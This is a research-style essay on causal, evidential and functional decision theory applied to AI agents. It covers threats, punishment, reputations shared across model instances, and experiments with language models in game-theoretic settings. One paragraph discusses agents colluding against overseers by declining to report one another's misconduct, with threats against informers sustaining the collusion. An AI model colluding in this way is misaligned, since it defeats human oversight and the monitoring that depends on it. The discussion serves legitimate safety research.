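Soares and Fallenstein give an example of blackmail. A researcher who has an agent's original code can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays a $100 million ransom. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher obtains the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent does not rewrite itself to refuse payment. If it is sure that the researcher will release the virus, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change, because refusing would cost it $50 million more than paying the ransom.

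Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes what a CDT agent would build if it could write its own successor. In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what it would build. The successor still takes both boxes even if the predictor makes its prediction next year, as long as the prediction is based on an earlier copy of the original agent. Any further agents that the successor builds follow the same rule.

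The gap is narrower if B can't tell its opponents apart. Suppose a share r of them will read today's code and the rest have only yesterday's copy. Even if B assumes that everyone with the old copy will defect, it gets an average of −6(1 − r) by rewriting itself and −5 by not doing so, so it rewrites itself when r is above 1/6. The old copy contains the same reasoning, so opponents who have only that copy can predict the rewrite and also cooperate, even though B didn't rewrite itself to influence them. If B's new code could recognize these opponents, a CDT agent would exempt them from punishment, and they would defect.

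The agent's developer can also close the gap. Under CDT, a developer who is still designing an agent, and whose code nobody else has, should build one that punishes. But once the developer has released a model, others may keep the old version indefinitely. If A runs that copy, it can learn what B would decide about changing itself, but not the result of retraining that the developer did for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is a probability u that retraining has made B's response independent of the copy's, in which case A's prediction is right only half the time. The prediction's overall accuracy is then 1 − u/2, and if A has no other information, it will trust a prediction of punishment only if u is below 2/3.

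When A runs a copy of B, B can't be sure that it isn't that copy. As before, this uncertainty can lead a CDT agent to punish only if the agent cares about the real B's payoff.

### Many instances, one reputation

The question of whom an agent cares about also arises whenever many instances of a model run at once. The instances share one set of weights, the numbers that training produced. As *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Anyone who deals with one instance learns something about the others, so a reputation can belong to the weights and outlast any single encounter.

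Suppose that if an instance fails to punish a defection, M later opponents will find out and defect against other instances. Those instances would lose 5M in total, while punishing would reduce this instance's payoff by 1. If the instance weights their losses by w relative to its own, CDT recommends punishing when 5wM is greater than 1. When w is 1, a single later opponent is enough, but when w is 0.01, there must be more than 20. When w is 0, CDT recommends letting the defection pass, however large M is.

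Instances of the same model can have different goals even though they share weights. Two of them may negotiate for rival clients, and each may care only about its own client's result. An instance that works for the same company as the others is more like Schelling's insurance firm, which sues over one accident with the next accident in mind.

An FDT agent may punish even if it cares only about itself. Suppose A has staged defections against other instances and uses the results to predict B. B can't change those results, so if B is a selfish CDT agent, it doesn't punish A's defection. But as Topper notes, the same procedure given the same input produces the same output at any place or time. If the tested instances ran B's procedure on the same input, their response and B's are the same output, and an FDT agent counts that output's effect on A's prediction. CDT can also recommend punishing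 if the instances care about one another and can't tell a test from a real defection, because any defection might be a test that later opponents will rely on.

In practice, the inputs differ because each instance has its own instructions and memory, and language models usually generate text partly at random. One lenient response is therefore weak evidence of how the next instance will respond, so A would need many observations to judge whether the chance of punishment is above 2/3.

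Other features of software weaken reputations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that people can easily create, destroy and remotely deploy agents, so by default others may have little reason to trust them. An agent that its owner will delete after one encounter has no future of its own to protect, and one that can easily take a new name can leave a record of leniency behind. That report suggests giving agents unique identifiers, which would allow reputation systems like those of online marketplaces.

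An identifier for a single instance stops being useful when that instance ends. An identifier for the weights covers instances with very different instructions, and further training may change the weights. An identifier for the company that runs the agent lasts longer and gives the company a reason to care how every instance behaves, but A learns more about the company's policy than about this particular agent. A record also requires someone to monitor what agents do, which threatens privacy. Because companies may claim to run one agent while running another, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also discusses cryptographic proofs of which computation took place. Such a proof would make it harder for B to show A one program and run another.

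### The same tools make threats work

Everything that makes B's deterrent credible can also help an extortionist. In the earlier robbery example, the robber could submit a program that plants the bomb regardless of B's policy. If B's program reads this and pays, the robber gets 4 and B gets −5, which is also an equilibrium. Escrow, mediators and smart contracts can enforce a commitment from outside, but they don't by themselves distinguish a fair demand from an unfair one.

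*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives an example of an assurance that helps an extortionist. Ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment. According to the report, AI-controlled weapons could also make coercion more common by making threats credible even when they are tied to complicated demands. The report suggests that a reputation for carrying out costly threats may be harder to exploit than a commitment device, because the threatener must bear the losses of building the reputation and escape punishment for it.

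Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI agents may cooperate against the people overseeing them. Some safety methods rely on one agent reporting another's misconduct. If both agents do better when neither reports than when both do, but each is tempted to report, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding. In simulations, greater transparency between agents increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that evolved. Duclaux and colleagues therefore suggest that designers control how much agents can learn about one another. A believable threat to punish informers could also support collusion, so a developer may want agents that can deter outsiders but can't make binding threats to each other.

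Automatic retaliation is also dangerous when it responds to a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes Perimeter, the Soviet system known as "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it left little chance to stop the launch. Human supervision doesn't always prevent errors. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it.

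Keeping a human in control weakens a threat but need not destroy it. In the punishment game, A cooperates if it thinks punishment is more than 2/3 likely, so people could cancel just under a third of B's punishments and A would still cooperate. Harsher punishments allow more discretion. If punishment left A with −36 instead of −2, a probability just over 10 percent would deter A from defecting, and people could cancel almost nine punishments in ten. But people may be least willing to carry out the most destructive threats, as Kavka's leaders would be, and if A expects them to cancel every time, it has no reason to cooperate.

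## Experiments with AI agents

Most current AI agents run on language models, which researchers can test in the same games as people. An experiment could distinguish FDT from its rivals by having a model decide whether to punish an accurate predictor in a single game that nobody else would hear about. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this. Existing studies test whether models retaliate or pay to punish and, separately, how they reason about predictors and copies.

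### Partners who defect

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 with partners who followed either a generous strategy or a more exploitative one. Each model completed ten runs in each condition. On average, the models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with exploitative ones. They also cooperated more when the partner had a good reputation (62 percent) than when it had a bad one (42 percent).

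A CDT agent would do much the same, because withdrawing cooperation can change how a partner behaves later. Answering defection with defection also benefits the retaliator immediately, unlike B's punishment.

A known last round is more informative, because players have no future rounds to consider. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got nothing. The models knew how many rounds there would be and saw the full history. These are the cooperation rates of three of the models across the ten-round cooperation games.

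| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | at least 99% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in round nine, then stopped completely. It behaved like the ordinary B in Kreps and Wilson's model, who keeps up a reputation only while it is useful.

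Claude often cooperated in the last round, which CDT would not advise for an agent that cares only about points. But FDT would advise it only if the partner's choice depended on Claude's, and the prompt described the partner only as "another player". In its written reasoning, Claude mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso also acknowledges that the Claude models may not be inclined to apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation.

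Results for one model may not hold for another. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's models became more cooperative. By contrast, in the tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Google's models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even among hostile players, against whom they did very badly. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which a capable model did well in repeated prisoner's dilemmas but failed in games that require coordination.

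*The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds models saw, from 0 to 80, in four social dilemmas and concluded that longer memories erode cooperation. But when Llama 3.3 70B answered without reasoning first, it cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, however much history it saw. In some of the other games, models that answered without reasoning first gave very different results from run to run, which the paper attributes to instability rather than systematic retaliation.

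### Threats in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The conflict escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, even under acute pressure, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely.

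Credible threats often failed to deter here, even though they are supposed to. The outcome looks more like the clash between a committed defector and a committed punisher.

Payne's study doesn't show which decision theory the models followed. Standing firm early in a crisis may benefit a leader later in the same crisis, so CDT can recommend escalation. Payne also finds support for Schelling's ideas about commitment, but language models have learned from many texts about nuclear strategy, including some influenced by Schelling, and may have been playing leaders as those texts portray them.

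### Paying to punish

Public goods games with punishment come closer to B's choice, because punishing lowers the punisher's own score. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran one with twelve open-weight models. The rules were close to those Herrmann and colleagues used with people. Each agent received 20 points per round and could give up 1 point to take 3 from another agent.

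For the median model, agents spent points on punishment in 97 percent of runs, and the median spending was 2.5 points per agent per round. But the option to punish did not raise contributions as it does among people. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, last-round contributions fell, in one case by about half of the 20 points. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished anyone, and their contributions didn't change.

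Teo's experiment with six sizes of an older model, Qwen 2.5, suggests that punishment may fail partly because agents often don't aim it at low contributors. Teo used the same payoffs and told agents in the prompt that their targets would not know who had punished them. Last-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.3 tokens lower with punishment available than without it, whereas in the human data they were about 12 tokens higher. Three of the six sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest clearly targeted low contributors.

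Teo found almost no sign that the models punished out of revenge for earlier punishment, as people who punish cooperators often seem to do. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the three model sizes that targeted high contributors did so even in the first round, before any agent had been punished. Calling the sanction a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference. Teo warns that the pattern of targets was unstable, and that the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment, so the true amount of punishment may be higher.

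An agent that punishes the highest contributor isn't deterring free-riding, so neither CDT nor FDT explains its choice. The models also didn't adjust to the approaching end of the game. When the prompt announced the final round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. However, it contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another than when the game had a fixed end. Teo concludes that these models recall a typical response to a type of game instead of reasoning back from its last move. If so, their departure from CDT in the last round isn't evidence that they follow FDT.

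Some models prefer rewarding others to punishing them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven instances of one model played 15 rounds, and in each round they chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, each of which could add 1 to another member's payoff or subtract 3 from it. Most models completed five runs.

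| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning setting, one run) | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did but hardly punished anyone. o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, often argued that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff.

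The players had new labels in every round, so none of them could build a personal reputation. Punishing might still have improved the group's behaviour in later rounds, so a CDT agent could have had a reason to punish. All seven players were instances of the same model. An FDT agent that knew this would have had a direct reason to contribute, but this information wasn't in the game's rules.

### Punishment with nothing to gain later

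In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing a positive offer is therefore costly punishment, and it cannot improve later offers if the game is played only once.

Bin Tareaf gave models a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points. Two older models, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, refused nearly all of them. A preference for fairness might explain why a model refused 10 points, and so might FDT if the model thought the proposer had predicted its answer, but neither explains why a model would refuse an equal split.

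Bin Tareaf then changed the rules so that a player who refused received 40 points. The best policy was now to refuse anything below 40. Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason, did so. Qwen3-32B refused offers below about 30, which is close to where people tend to start refusing in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. In a repeated dilemma with altered payoffs, three of ten models defected in the last round even though cooperating now had the higher payoff. They seem to have reproduced a familiar pattern regardless of whether it fitted the payoffs.

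In *Outraged AI* (2025), people and language models watched one player divide 30 points with another. The division did not harm these observers, but they could give up between 0 and 9 of their own 10 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The paper concludes that language models put emotion before cost when they enforce fairness. An FDT agent that cared only about its own points would have no reason to punish unless the divider's choice depended on a prediction of the agent's response. A model that punishes here may have learned a preference for fairness from human writing, or may be imitating people who have one.

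### Views about predictors and copies

Some recent models favour FDT when asked directly. According to the forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred it in 100 out of 100 samples. These are stated opinions, and a model may repeat arguments for FDT that it has read but not act on them when doing so would lower its score.

The main test of such views is DTBench, which builds on a 2024 dataset by Oesterheld and colleagues. According to the research group Epoch AI, it contains 407 questions about Newcomb-like problems that have correct answers and 130 that ask for the model's own attitude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also includes an evaluation of decision theory, which suggests that developers are now interested in the subject.

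As *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains, DTBench marks each answer to an attitude question as agreeing with EDT, CDT, both or neither. More capable models tend to agree more with EDT. But EDT and CDT both recommend leaving a defection unpunished, and only FDT recommends punishing it, so we can't tell from a high EDT score whether a model would punish.

Emery Cooper, who works on the benchmark, examined 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. The EDT and FDT answers were the same for 13 of them, and only 2 depended on whether the agent should take account of what it had already observed. In one of the 13, which resembled the smoking lesion problem, Opus chose the equivalent of not smoking, which contradicts FDT and, in Cooper's view, a careful version of EDT.

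In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a partner resembles them. Nine models played a single prisoner's dilemma after reading that they and their partner were similar to a given degree, from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

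Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, as CDT recommends, and often treated its partner as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, where it did so 70 percent of the time, but it never cooperated at higher levels.

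This is the best evidence so far that some models act on a non-causal dependence between their own choice and their partner's. The models wrote mainly about maximizing their own payoff and rarely appealed to the common good, so kindness is an unlikely explanation for their cooperation. But the players moved without seeing each other's choice, and EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating with a sufficiently similar partner in that position. The experiment therefore doesn't test B's position in the punishment game, where B has already seen A's move.

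The models' behavior also didn't always depend on what the similarity score measured. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. Gemini, Grok and one Qwen model cooperated when the prompt stated that a score existed but was unavailable.

### Training that favours causal reasoning

Further training can change how a model reasons about its copies. The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on prisoner's dilemmas against itself. If both instances cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. A lone defector got 2 and its partner lost 1.

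The training program sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each one by its average result against the other 15. It reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and averages about −0.07. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors, and averages about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though 16 cooperators would average 1 and 16 defectors would average 0.

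After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory when asked an open question. On DTBench, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. Kimi agreed that cooperating with a twin was irrational in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes this as a demonstration that the effect is possible, since developers are unlikely to train a commercial model on exactly these games. Still, the result shows that a model's decision theory can be a by-product of how its training assigns credit. A developer could unintentionally produce an agent that doesn't punish defection.

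### An experiment that would separate the theories

In a suitable test, the model would play B in the punishment game against a simple program playing A. The program would predict, with known accuracy p, how B responds to defection, and would cooperate only if it predicted punishment. The experimenters would explain all this to B and ask it to maximize its own points. They would independently vary p, whether B chooses before or after seeing A's move, and whether later partners learn what B did.

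The table shows what each kind of agent should do. The vengeful causal reasoner values revenge at 2 points, and the other three agents care only about the stated payoffs. "Public" means that one later partner will cooperate only if B punishes.

| B's situation | CDT | EDT | FDT | Vengeful CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has seen the defection, p = 0.5, private | Let it pass | Let it pass | Let it pass | Punish |
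| Has seen the defection, p = 0.9, private | Let it pass | Let it pass | Punish | Punish |
| Must choose a response before seeing A's move, p = 0.9, private | Let it pass | Punish | Punish | Punish |
| Has seen the defection, p = 0.5, public | Punish | Punish | Punish | Punish |

All four agents punish when the choice is public, so experiments with repeated games can't distinguish them. Only an FDT agent punishes a private defection when A's forecast was accurate but doesn't punish it when A was guessing.

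Varying the cost of punishment is a more demanding test. An FDT agent's accuracy threshold should rise from 0.55 when punishment costs 1 point to 0.67 when it costs 5 and 0.83 when it costs 20. The vengeful agent ignores the accuracy p, so it punishes at every level of p when the cost is 1 and at none when the cost is 5.

However, a model might imitate human anger, which may also depend on how much A knew. To test for this, the experimenters could give A two kinds of forecast, each 90 percent accurate. One would depend on how B decides. The other would come from statistics about similar models and would have been the same however B decided. A is equally well informed in both cases, so anger should be equal too, but an FDT agent would punish only in the first. In another version, A would receive no payoffs, so B would give up a point to "punish" A without hurting anyone. An FDT agent would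 still do it, while an agent moved by revenge or fairness would have no reason to.

Experiments need unfamiliar games to rule out the possibility that a model is imitating texts about decision theory. The prompts should avoid words such as "punish" and "predictor", and some should reverse the program's rule, so that A cooperates when it forecasts leniency. Under the reversed rule, with p at 0.9, B would average −0.5 by letting defections pass and −5.4 by punishing them. A model that had only learned to associate accurate predictors with punishment would choose wrongly. The order of the options should also vary, since Bin Tareaf found that swapping two actions in the list lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

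The program should make its forecast with a separate classifier, trained on the model's answers to other questions, rather than by running a copy of B. If it ran a copy, a CDT agent that thought it might be that copy could punish too. The experimenters would have to check the classifier's accuracy on versions of the model that punish and on versions that don't.

Such a test needs many games. If p is 0.9, a model that always punishes faces a defection only once in ten games, so collecting 100 responses to defection takes about 1,000 games. Several of the studies above used ten samples, which would often be too few to distinguish a model that punishes half the time from one that punishes 70 percent of the time.

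Experimenters see every choice a model makes in an experiment, so none is completely private. A model might expect its answer to affect how people train or treat later versions, which would give even a CDT agent a reason to protect its reputation. But that reason would be the same whether A had guessed or made an accurate forecast, so it could not explain why a model punished only in the second case.
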